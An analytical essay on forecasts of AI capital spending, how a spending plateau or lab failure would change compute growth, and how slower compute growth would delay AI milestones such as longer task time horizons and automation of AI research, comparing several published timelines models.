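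Estimates of memory's share of spending differ. TrendForce (2026) puts it at 68% of cloud companies' capex in 2027, and Deloitte at 36% of data-center investment. TrendForce's figure looks too high, since it exceeds the 65% of capex that Alphabet spends on all servers and networking equipment.

A plateau in spending would make memory cheaper. Deloitte expects memory sales to pass $1 trillion in 2027, up from $230 billion in 2025, mostly because of higher prices. If AI companies stopped raising their budgets just as new memory factories opened, suppliers would have to compete for orders again. Higher memory costs would therefore slow compute growth the most if spending flattened in 2027, while supply was still tight. For a longer plateau, compute growth of 30% to 45% a year seems reasonable.

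### What analysts expect companies to spend

Analysts already expect something close to a plateau after 2027. In the consensus forecast shown by Vanguard, an investment company, hyperscaler capex rises 87% in 2026 and about 42% in 2027, then stays roughly level to 2030. UBS, a bank, also expects growth to slow sharply in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*. TrendForce's forecast, reported in EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026), covers the five hyperscalers and four Chinese companies.

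| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus for hyperscalers (Vanguard) | $777 billion | $1.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| All AI capex (UBS) | $1 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion | n/a | n/a |
| Nine cloud companies (TrendForce) | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion | n/a | n/a | n/a |

Some of the expected growth in spending would buy no extra compute. In October, TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 growth in capital spending by the nine largest cloud providers from 50% to 60%, which adds about $96 billion. 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026) attributes the change mainly to higher server prices, component shortages and suppliers asking for payment in advance.

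The consensus spending in Vanguard's chart would give much less compute than AI forecasts assume. Capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. Starting from that rate, the world's stock of compute would grow about 8-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030 if chips improved 30% a year, and about 11-fold if they improved 45%. If 2.6-fold yearly growth continued, the stock would grow 46-fold.

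This would make Epoch AI's projection of a training run 1,000 times larger by 2030 almost impossible to meet. On the consensus path, the world's capacity would grow only 22- to 29-fold from the end of 2025, instead of 64-fold. If a run uses 2.5% of the world's capacity today, a run 1,000 times larger would need 86% to 115% of the world's capacity in 2030, unless the lab trained for much longer.

But analysts' forecasts for 2026 were much too low:

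- After the third-quarter results of 2025, the consensus was $527 billion, according to Goldman Sachs.
- In November 2025, Chalfin and Pugh (2025), in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates*, expected $602 billion from the top five companies.
- In February, Chalfin and Pugh (2026), in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026*, raised that to $750 billion.
- In May, TrendForce raised its growth forecast for nine companies from 61% to 79%, according to Evertiq's *AI boom pushes hyperscaler CapEx towards USD 830 billion in 2026* (2026). By October it was 106%.

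Forecasts for 2027 have also risen. In July, *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Read) reported that UBS expected hyperscaler capex to grow only 25% in 2027. UBS's November forecast has all AI capex growing 40%. A Barron's analysis in *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Dow Jones, 2026) found that analysts had raised their 2027 estimates for the five hyperscalers by an average of 183%, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade.

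Forecasts may therefore be flat after 2027 only because analysts are reluctant to extend fast growth into years for which companies have given no guidance. If they later raised the 2030 forecast by the usual 33%, it would come to $1.6 trillion. If they instead raised it by 183%, matching their largest errors in a decade, it would come to $3.4 trillion, which is growth of about 45% a year from 2026. That is still only about half of the $6.5 trillion that spending would reach if it kept growing at its recent rate of 70% a year.

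### If spending reaches a plateau

A cautious assumption is that a frontier lab's share of the world's compute stays constant while spending is flat. Its compute would then grow by a factor of 1.87 in the first year and 1.60 in the second.

If a lab's spending stopped growing, its largest training run could still grow at the old pace for about two years. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. If the largest run kept growing fivefold a year, it would take 19% of the lab's compute after one year and 58% after two. In the third year it would require more compute than the lab had, so from then on it could grow only about as fast as the lab's total compute.

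Finding a large enough site would probably not be the main obstacle. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Companies with flat budgets could still build record-sized data centers by building fewer of them.

Experiments would come under pressure sooner, because they compete with paying customers as well as with the training run. Suppose the lab starts with half its compute on inference and customers need twice as much each year:

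| | Total compute | Inference | Left for R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one year | 1.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| After two years | 2.99 | 2.00 | 0.99 |
| After three years | 4.46 | 4.00 | 0.46 |

R&D compute grows by almost three-quarters in the first year, barely grows in the second and halves in the third. The lab could avoid this by raising prices or by serving each request with less compute. But investors who had just refused to fund more growth would probably want the lab to serve customers first. A lab that also protected its largest training run would have to make nearly all the cuts to experiments.

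### If investment falls and leaves cheap capacity

A fall in investment leaves surplus chips only if demand is also weak. When spending halves, the stock of compute still grows 43% in the first year. If customers need only 20% more compute, about a sixth of the chips are idle and rental prices fall. But if spending halves because lenders withdraw while customers' needs are doubling, chips become scarcer and rental prices rise.

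With a surplus of compute, inference would be cheap and plentiful. Labs could move idle inference chips to experiments, most of which are small enough to run on whatever chips are available. The largest training run would benefit less, because it needs many chips at one site or at several well-connected sites, and companies would probably cancel some of the largest new data centers.

Lower rents would help the leading labs less than their rivals, because the leaders have signed long contracts at the old prices. Suppose a lab spends $50 billion a year on compute, $40 billion of it under contracts it cannot leave. If weak sales reduce its budget to $45 billion, it has $5 billion left for other chips instead of $10 billion. If rents also halve, that $5 billion rents as many chips as the $10 billion did, so the lab's total compute stays the same. A developer with cash and few commitments could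 double its compute for the same money, so the leaders might lose much of their advantage in scale.

John Turner, a financial historian quoted by Dow Jones, calls this kind of episode a "useful bubble", in which investors lose money but society keeps the infrastructure, as happened with nineteenth-century railways. The comparison holds for power connections and buildings, but much less for chips, because a railway lasts for decades and most of the surplus chips would be old within five years. Labs would have cheap compute for a few years, but after that compute would grow very slowly unless investment recovered.

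### If a major lab fails

If a lab failed, most of its chips would keep running, because the cloud companies and other firms that own them would look for new customers. By Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, Anthropic's compute would have grown 2.5-fold if OpenAI had failed and Anthropic had taken over all of OpenAI's compute. If Anthropic had failed and OpenAI had taken over all of Anthropic's, OpenAI's compute would have grown 1.7-fold. Either increase is comparable to a year of growth if spending were flat, but it would happen only once.

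If OpenAI failed and all its customers moved to Anthropic, about half the chips Anthropic inherited from OpenAI would be needed to serve them. The other half would increase Anthropic's R&D compute about 2.2-fold. Anthropic could then do a larger training run and more experiments, even though the total number of chips in the world had not grown.

The gain for AI research as a whole would be smaller. Rival labs presumably repeat many of one another's experiments, so combining their compute would avoid some duplication. But one large research program would end, and the surviving lab might not be able to hire that program's researchers or learn its methods. The surviving lab might also need months to adapt its software, since a chip's performance in practice depends heavily on software support, as Epoch AI notes. And the chips' owners would rent them to whoever paid most, which might be a company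 that wanted them for advertising or smaller models.

UBS considers project delays and consolidation more likely than a broad collapse in spending. It estimates that specialist hosts such as CoreWeave account for only about 8% of AI capex. If all of them stopped ordering and nobody replaced their orders, the world's stock of compute would grow by a factor of 1.80 in the first year of a plateau instead of 1.87. A frontier lab's failure could do far more damage, because hyperscalers are building data centers that the labs have promised to rent. If lenders and landlords also lost confidence in the remaining labs, those labs would take over a lot of compute but then struggle to get more.

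## How much would slower compute growth delay AI milestones?

If spending went flat, the world's stock of compute would eventually grow only 30% to 45% a year, compared with 2.6-fold a year recently. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues made the most explicit estimate of how such a slowdown would affect AI progress. They forecast AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled human. METR measures time horizon on software tasks and found that it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

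### From compute growth to longer tasks

The model has four quantities. Y is the time horizon, C is the compute a lab uses for training, E is the compute it uses for experiments, and A is the gain from better algorithms. Effective compute is A × C. The first assumption is that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

The second assumption is that algorithms improve through experiments:

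rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E stayed fixed, the percentage growth of A would keep falling. If E grows steadily, the growth of A settles at the rate where the two effects cancel:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues then use the fact that time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates. This implies that a 1% increase in effective compute has always lengthened the time horizon by about the same percentage, γ. If labs also keep dividing their R&D compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, the result is:

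growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

All the growth rates are logarithmic. Extra compute helps through both larger training runs (the 1 in the brackets) and better algorithms (λ/β). If compute growth halves, so does the growth of time horizons.

The steady trends alone can't establish this. Staff, data and revenue grew over the same years, and any of them could have driven algorithmic progress. The proportional result follows from the assumption that experiments, not researchers (human or AI), limit progress. That assumption also rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms on fixed hardware.

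### A test on two model families

If γ is constant, time horizon plotted against training compute should form a straight line on logarithmic axes for models built with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each family includes models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

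A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well, with an R-squared of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit). The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every Llama size on the same amount of text, so the largest model had too little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the R-squared to 0.949 and gave a γ of about 0.45. On that estimate, ten times more effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times longer.

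The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but only two model families. It also tests just the first half of the model, the link from effective compute to time horizon. It provides no evidence that algorithms would improve more slowly if labs ran fewer experiments, which is the assumption the forecast depends on most.

The estimate of γ also implies algorithmic progress of roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to earlier estimates. The 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so this agreement only weakly supports the estimate of γ.

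### The delay under OpenAI's projected spending

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend would suggest. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

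Harder milestones slip more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown:

delay = years from the slowdown to the milestone on the old trend × (stretch − 1)

The stretch is the factor by which the doubling time lengthens. If the stretch is 2, a milestone due one year after the slowdown is delayed by one year, and one due five years after is delayed by five. Milestones due before the slowdown are not delayed. Time horizons at 80% reliability are shorter than those at 50%, so they are further from a given milestone when compute growth slows.

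Two checks in the paper's appendices change the result by very different amounts. The first adds human researchers as a second input to algorithmic progress. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The second lets γ fall as compute rises, to reflect the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data. The ability to do one-week tasks at 50% reliability then arrives seven years late instead of two. The evidence for flattening is weak, but a forecaster who accepts it should expect much longer delays than the paper's main estimates.

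### If compute grew only 30% a year

A more extreme case is a fall in compute growth from fourfold to 1.3-fold a year, the rate that better chips alone would eventually provide. The doubling time lengthens by:

ln 4 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 5.3 times

If compute growth slowed from fourfold a year to 30% a year, the assumed rate of chip improvement, a seven-month doubling time would become 37 months and a four-month one 21 months, or about 5.3 times as long. Doubling times would become 6.1 times as long if growth started at fivefold a year, the top of the past range in Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*. If growth started at fourfold but chips improved 45% a year, they would become 3.7 times as long.

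The researcher check matters much more here than when compute growth only halves. With the same estimates and staff still growing 1.6-fold a year, the doubling time lengthens by a factor of about 3.3 instead of 5.3. If the lab also stopped hiring, as a lab that had lost its investors probably would, the factor would be about 6.2.

The formula also assumes that algorithmic progress slows immediately. Whitfill and colleagues argue that it adjusts to new compute growth within months, or slightly longer in a slowdown. That seems too fast for this extreme case, because the lab would still have all its existing chips and could keep running as many experiments as before. With β at 1 and λ at 0.95, algorithms would improve 2.5-fold in the first year after the drop and 1.8-fold in the second, before slowing toward the formula's 1.28-fold a year. Over five years, time horizons would become about six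 times longer, rather than the three times that the formula gives. The slowdown is severe either way, since time horizons would have become about 460 times longer on the old trend.

Flat spending also would not slow compute growth to 1.3-fold a year immediately. If no chips were retired, the stock would grow 8.8-fold over five years. A lab with a constant share of it would gain as much compute in that time as it would from 19 months of fourfold annual growth. By the proportional rule, five years of flat budgets would therefore yield roughly 19 months of progress at the old pace.

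### Faster time horizons and bigger budgets

Both inputs have changed since the paper appeared. Time horizons have grown faster than a seven-month doubling time implies. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. According to Naam, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of about four hours at 80% reliability early that year.

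If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles faster, a compute slowdown still multiplies the remaining time to each milestone by the same factor, but more milestones arrive before the slowdown begins. These estimates assume a starting point of four hours at 80% reliability, 160 working hours in a month, and compute growth that falls to 1.3-fold a year early in 2028. With a seven-month doubling time, one-month tasks would arrive almost five years later than their original date in 2029. With a four-month doubling time, they would arrive late in 2027, before the slowdown. One-year tasks would be delayed by about 14 years with the seven-month doubling time and about four years with the four-month one.

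The recent speed may not last, though. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Kokotajlo thought a likely cause was labs' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of a lab's training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. He expected progress to fall back toward its long-run rate around then, but the trend has not obviously slowed since.

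OpenAI's experience in 2025 also counts somewhat against the proportional rule. Its total compute grew about fourfold, but its R&D compute grew only about 2.7-fold because inference took a growing share. Under the rule, time horizons should have taken about 1.4 times as long to double, but they grew faster than before. One year at one lab is weak evidence, especially since labs were also finding better uses for their training compute.

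OpenAI's spending plans have risen too. It now plans to spend a total of $856 billion from 2026 through 2030. Starting from $50 billion in 2026, its spending would have to grow about 64% a year. If chips improve 30% a year, OpenAI's compute would grow 2.1-fold a year and take 1.8 times as long to double as it would with fourfold annual growth. Under February's $600 billion target, spread over the same years, it would have taken 2.2 times as long.

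So even the larger plan implies a slowdown. If a four-month doubling time became 1.8 times as long, it would be just over seven months, about the pace of 2019 to 2025. This is much milder than the extreme case, but it assumes that investors supply the money OpenAI's plan needs.

### Could AI researchers make up for missing compute?

The main objection to these estimated delays is that AI could take over AI research. If AI improved algorithms, which in turn improved AI, and this process became self-sustaining, progress could accelerate without new chips, and a revenue gap would no longer matter much.

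Whether adding researchers can make up for slower compute growth depends on how easily research labor can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is well above 1, enough additional researchers can compensate for a fixed number of chips. If σ is near 0, researchers and chips have to grow together, and extra researchers mostly wait for their turn to run experiments.

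*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ from AI labs' data and got opposite results from two models. In the baseline model, compute and labor are strong substitutes. The alternative model assumes that researchers have to test ideas at close to the scale of the largest models, so experiments need more compute as training runs grow, and its estimate of σ is approximately 0. The data on research compute and wages are too limited to show which model is right.

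Researchers might be able to work with smaller experiments if they had to. Lifland, in the AI Futures Project's update, expects labs with vast amounts of AI labor to move toward research that needs less compute. A freeze in compute would also stop the largest training runs from growing, so experiments close to that scale would stop needing more compute, and a lab could keep running the same number of them each year. These points weaken the claim that research needs ever more compute, but they don't show that the same number of experiments would keep producing equally large improvements.

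AI could also choose experiments better. The AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste and treats it as the main way to make faster progress on a fixed number of chips. Its model estimates how long each doubling of the research speedup would take if only taste improved after AI had fully automated research. With the project's median settings from December 2025, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. If the first took six months, the first four doublings would take 32 months in total, and the first eight would take more than eight years.

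In 38% of the project's simulations, the doublings instead got faster. In 17%, each took at most about 70% as long as the last. If each took exactly 70% as long and the first took six months, the doublings would keep getting faster until the AI approached some limit on intelligence, and all of them together would fit within 20 months. These results make a software-only explosion a serious possibility but not the most likely outcome. The estimate of how quickly taste improves is also partly guesswork, based on how fast AI has passed through the human range at other skills.

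*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a different obstacle, the research tasks that only humans can do. Better AI makes each chip do more research and also shrinks the share of these tasks. The second effect matters because a few remaining human tasks can hold back all the others. The paper covers only the replacement of human researchers and leaves open whether experiments would become the bottleneck. AIs doing research also need chips, so a lab with fixed compute has to choose between running more of them and running more experiments, a tradeoff that Cunningham and colleagues also identify.

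### What the labs' own data show

The best evidence that AI already speeds up research is METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert these estimates into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. In their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by the time of the update was less than 4%.

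A 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress is a larger effect than a 1.7-fold increase in staff productivity, because experiments limit how much of the extra labor turns into progress. If the estimate is right, AI may have overcome at least part of the compute bottleneck.

But it doesn't show that progress could continue on fixed compute. Compute spending was growing fourfold a year, so Anthropic's AI researchers had far more chips each year. In an analysis Naam describes, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they don't settle how much of it came from AI. METR had access to internal data that the economists lacked, though outsiders can't check it. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said "it's hard to say exactly how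 much."

Google's leaders have made similar claims. *2027*, by therandomarchivist, recounts that Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement. Google's compute is also growing quickly, so this evidence has the same weakness. A better test would be a lab whose R&D compute stayed flat for a year while its models kept improving at the old rate, but no lab has published such a case.

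AI performance also depends on the kind of work. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, cited by the AI Futures Project in August, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, time horizons at 50% reliability are about 20 times longer on software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources, but two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies.

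Naam finds a much larger gap. From the companies' own data, he puts the 80% time horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Redwood Research and Naam use different reliability levels and methods, which may explain part of their disagreement. When Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work in November, none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard it sets for employees.

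The delay depends heavily on the size of this gap. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so at four months per doubling, real work would lag benchmarks by 20 months. If compute growth then fell to 1.3-fold a year and each doubling took 21 months, the lag would be almost nine years. A milestone that looks near on a benchmark may therefore be distant for real work, and a funding slowdown may delay it much more than the benchmark result.

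### How two timelines models treat compute

Some timelines models include both AI researchers and experimental compute, so they fall between the proportional rule and a software-only explosion. The simplest is in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa. Algorithmic efficiency S improves at the rate:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

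L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. As f rises, humans concentrate on the remaining tasks, so 90% automation has the same effect as ten times as many researchers. The fraction f rises with effective compute but never quite reaches 100%.

Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly, starting at twofold in 2030. His median date for 99% automation of AI R&D is 2032. He finds that the date depends most on how much harder improvements become to find and how quickly better AI turns into more automation. How credit is divided between labor and compute makes little difference, but only because both grow quickly in the model. He expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. His example of a wall includes slower growth in compute and staff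 around 2030.

Kwa's note doesn't model a funding slowdown, but its effect is easy to estimate from the note's equations. With every parameter at the middle of Kwa's range, they give 99% automation in August 2032, close to his own result. If compute growth instead slows to 1.3-fold a year from the start of 2028 and hiring continues as he assumes, 80% automation arrives about a month later, 90% about a year later, and 99% about six and a half years later, at the start of 2039.

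The last delay is so long because compute speeds up research more than labor does in this model. At the same middle values, going from no automation to 99% makes research only about 2.6 times as fast. Five years of 2.6-fold compute growth makes it about 27 times as fast. Automation still shortens the delay. Under the proportional rule, the same slowdown would delay 99% automation by about 12 years, nearly twice as long as in this model.

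The AI Futures Project's larger model also takes compute as an input, along with staff, coding ability and research taste. Slower compute growth leaves fewer chips for training and experiments. As AI automates more coding, further coding help matters less because the lab runs short of compute for experiments. In some simulations, the acceleration stops, and the lab doesn't reach superintelligence until it has more chips.

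The project has not published the effect of slower compute growth alone. The closest figure comes from its comparison of the December 2025 model with the one behind AI 2027. Assuming slower growth in the leading lab's compute and staff delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that could outperform the lab's whole coding team, by about a year. Counting experimental compute as an input to research, which the older model ignored, added about another year.

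In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began explicitly simulating the leading lab's training runs in its forecasting model, because a better algorithm helps only after the lab has trained an AI with it. This change made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and lets forecasters estimate the effect of policies that reduce compute. The compute projections still dated from December 2025. Halstead, one of the forecasters, already expected more AI capex than those projections assumed, so the forecasting model may start from too little compute.

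After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027. Their simple extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028. If they are right, a slowdown that began in 2028 would mostly come too late to delay this milestone, though it could still slow later progress. Zvi puts the probability of a 2027 arrival lower, at somewhat under 50%, which leaves a better than even chance that compute growth after 2027 still matters.

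### Delays compared

In the table, "2028 drop" means compute growth falls to 1.3-fold a year early in 2028. The proportional rule starts from fourfold growth and an 80% time horizon of four hours in early 2026, and METR's equations start from 2.6-fold growth. Each delay is measured against the same model's forecast without the slowdown, so the rows don't share a baseline.

| Milestone | Model | Assumption | Delay |
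|---|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's 2025 spending projection | 2 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | Whitfill and colleagues, diminishing returns | OpenAI's 2025 spending projection | 7 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's 2025 spending projection | 4 years |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's 2025 spending projection | 7 years |
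| One-week tasks, 80% reliability | Proportional rule | 2028 drop, 4- or 7-month doubling | None |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | Proportional rule | 2028 drop, 4-month doubling | None |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | Proportional rule | 2028 drop, 7-month doubling | About 5 years |
| One-year tasks, 80% reliability | Proportional rule | 2028 drop, 4-month doubling | About 4 years |
| One-year tasks, 80% reliability | Proportional rule | 2028 drop, 7-month doubling | About 14 years |
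| 80% of AI R&D automated | METR's equations | 2028 drop | About 1 month |
| 90% of AI R&D automated | METR's equations | 2028 drop | About 1 year |
| 99% of AI R&D automated | METR's equations | 2028 drop | About 6.5 years |
| Superhuman coder | AI Futures Project | Slower growth in compute and staff than in the AI 2027 model | About 1 year |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast | Slowdown begins in 2028 | None if the forecast is right |
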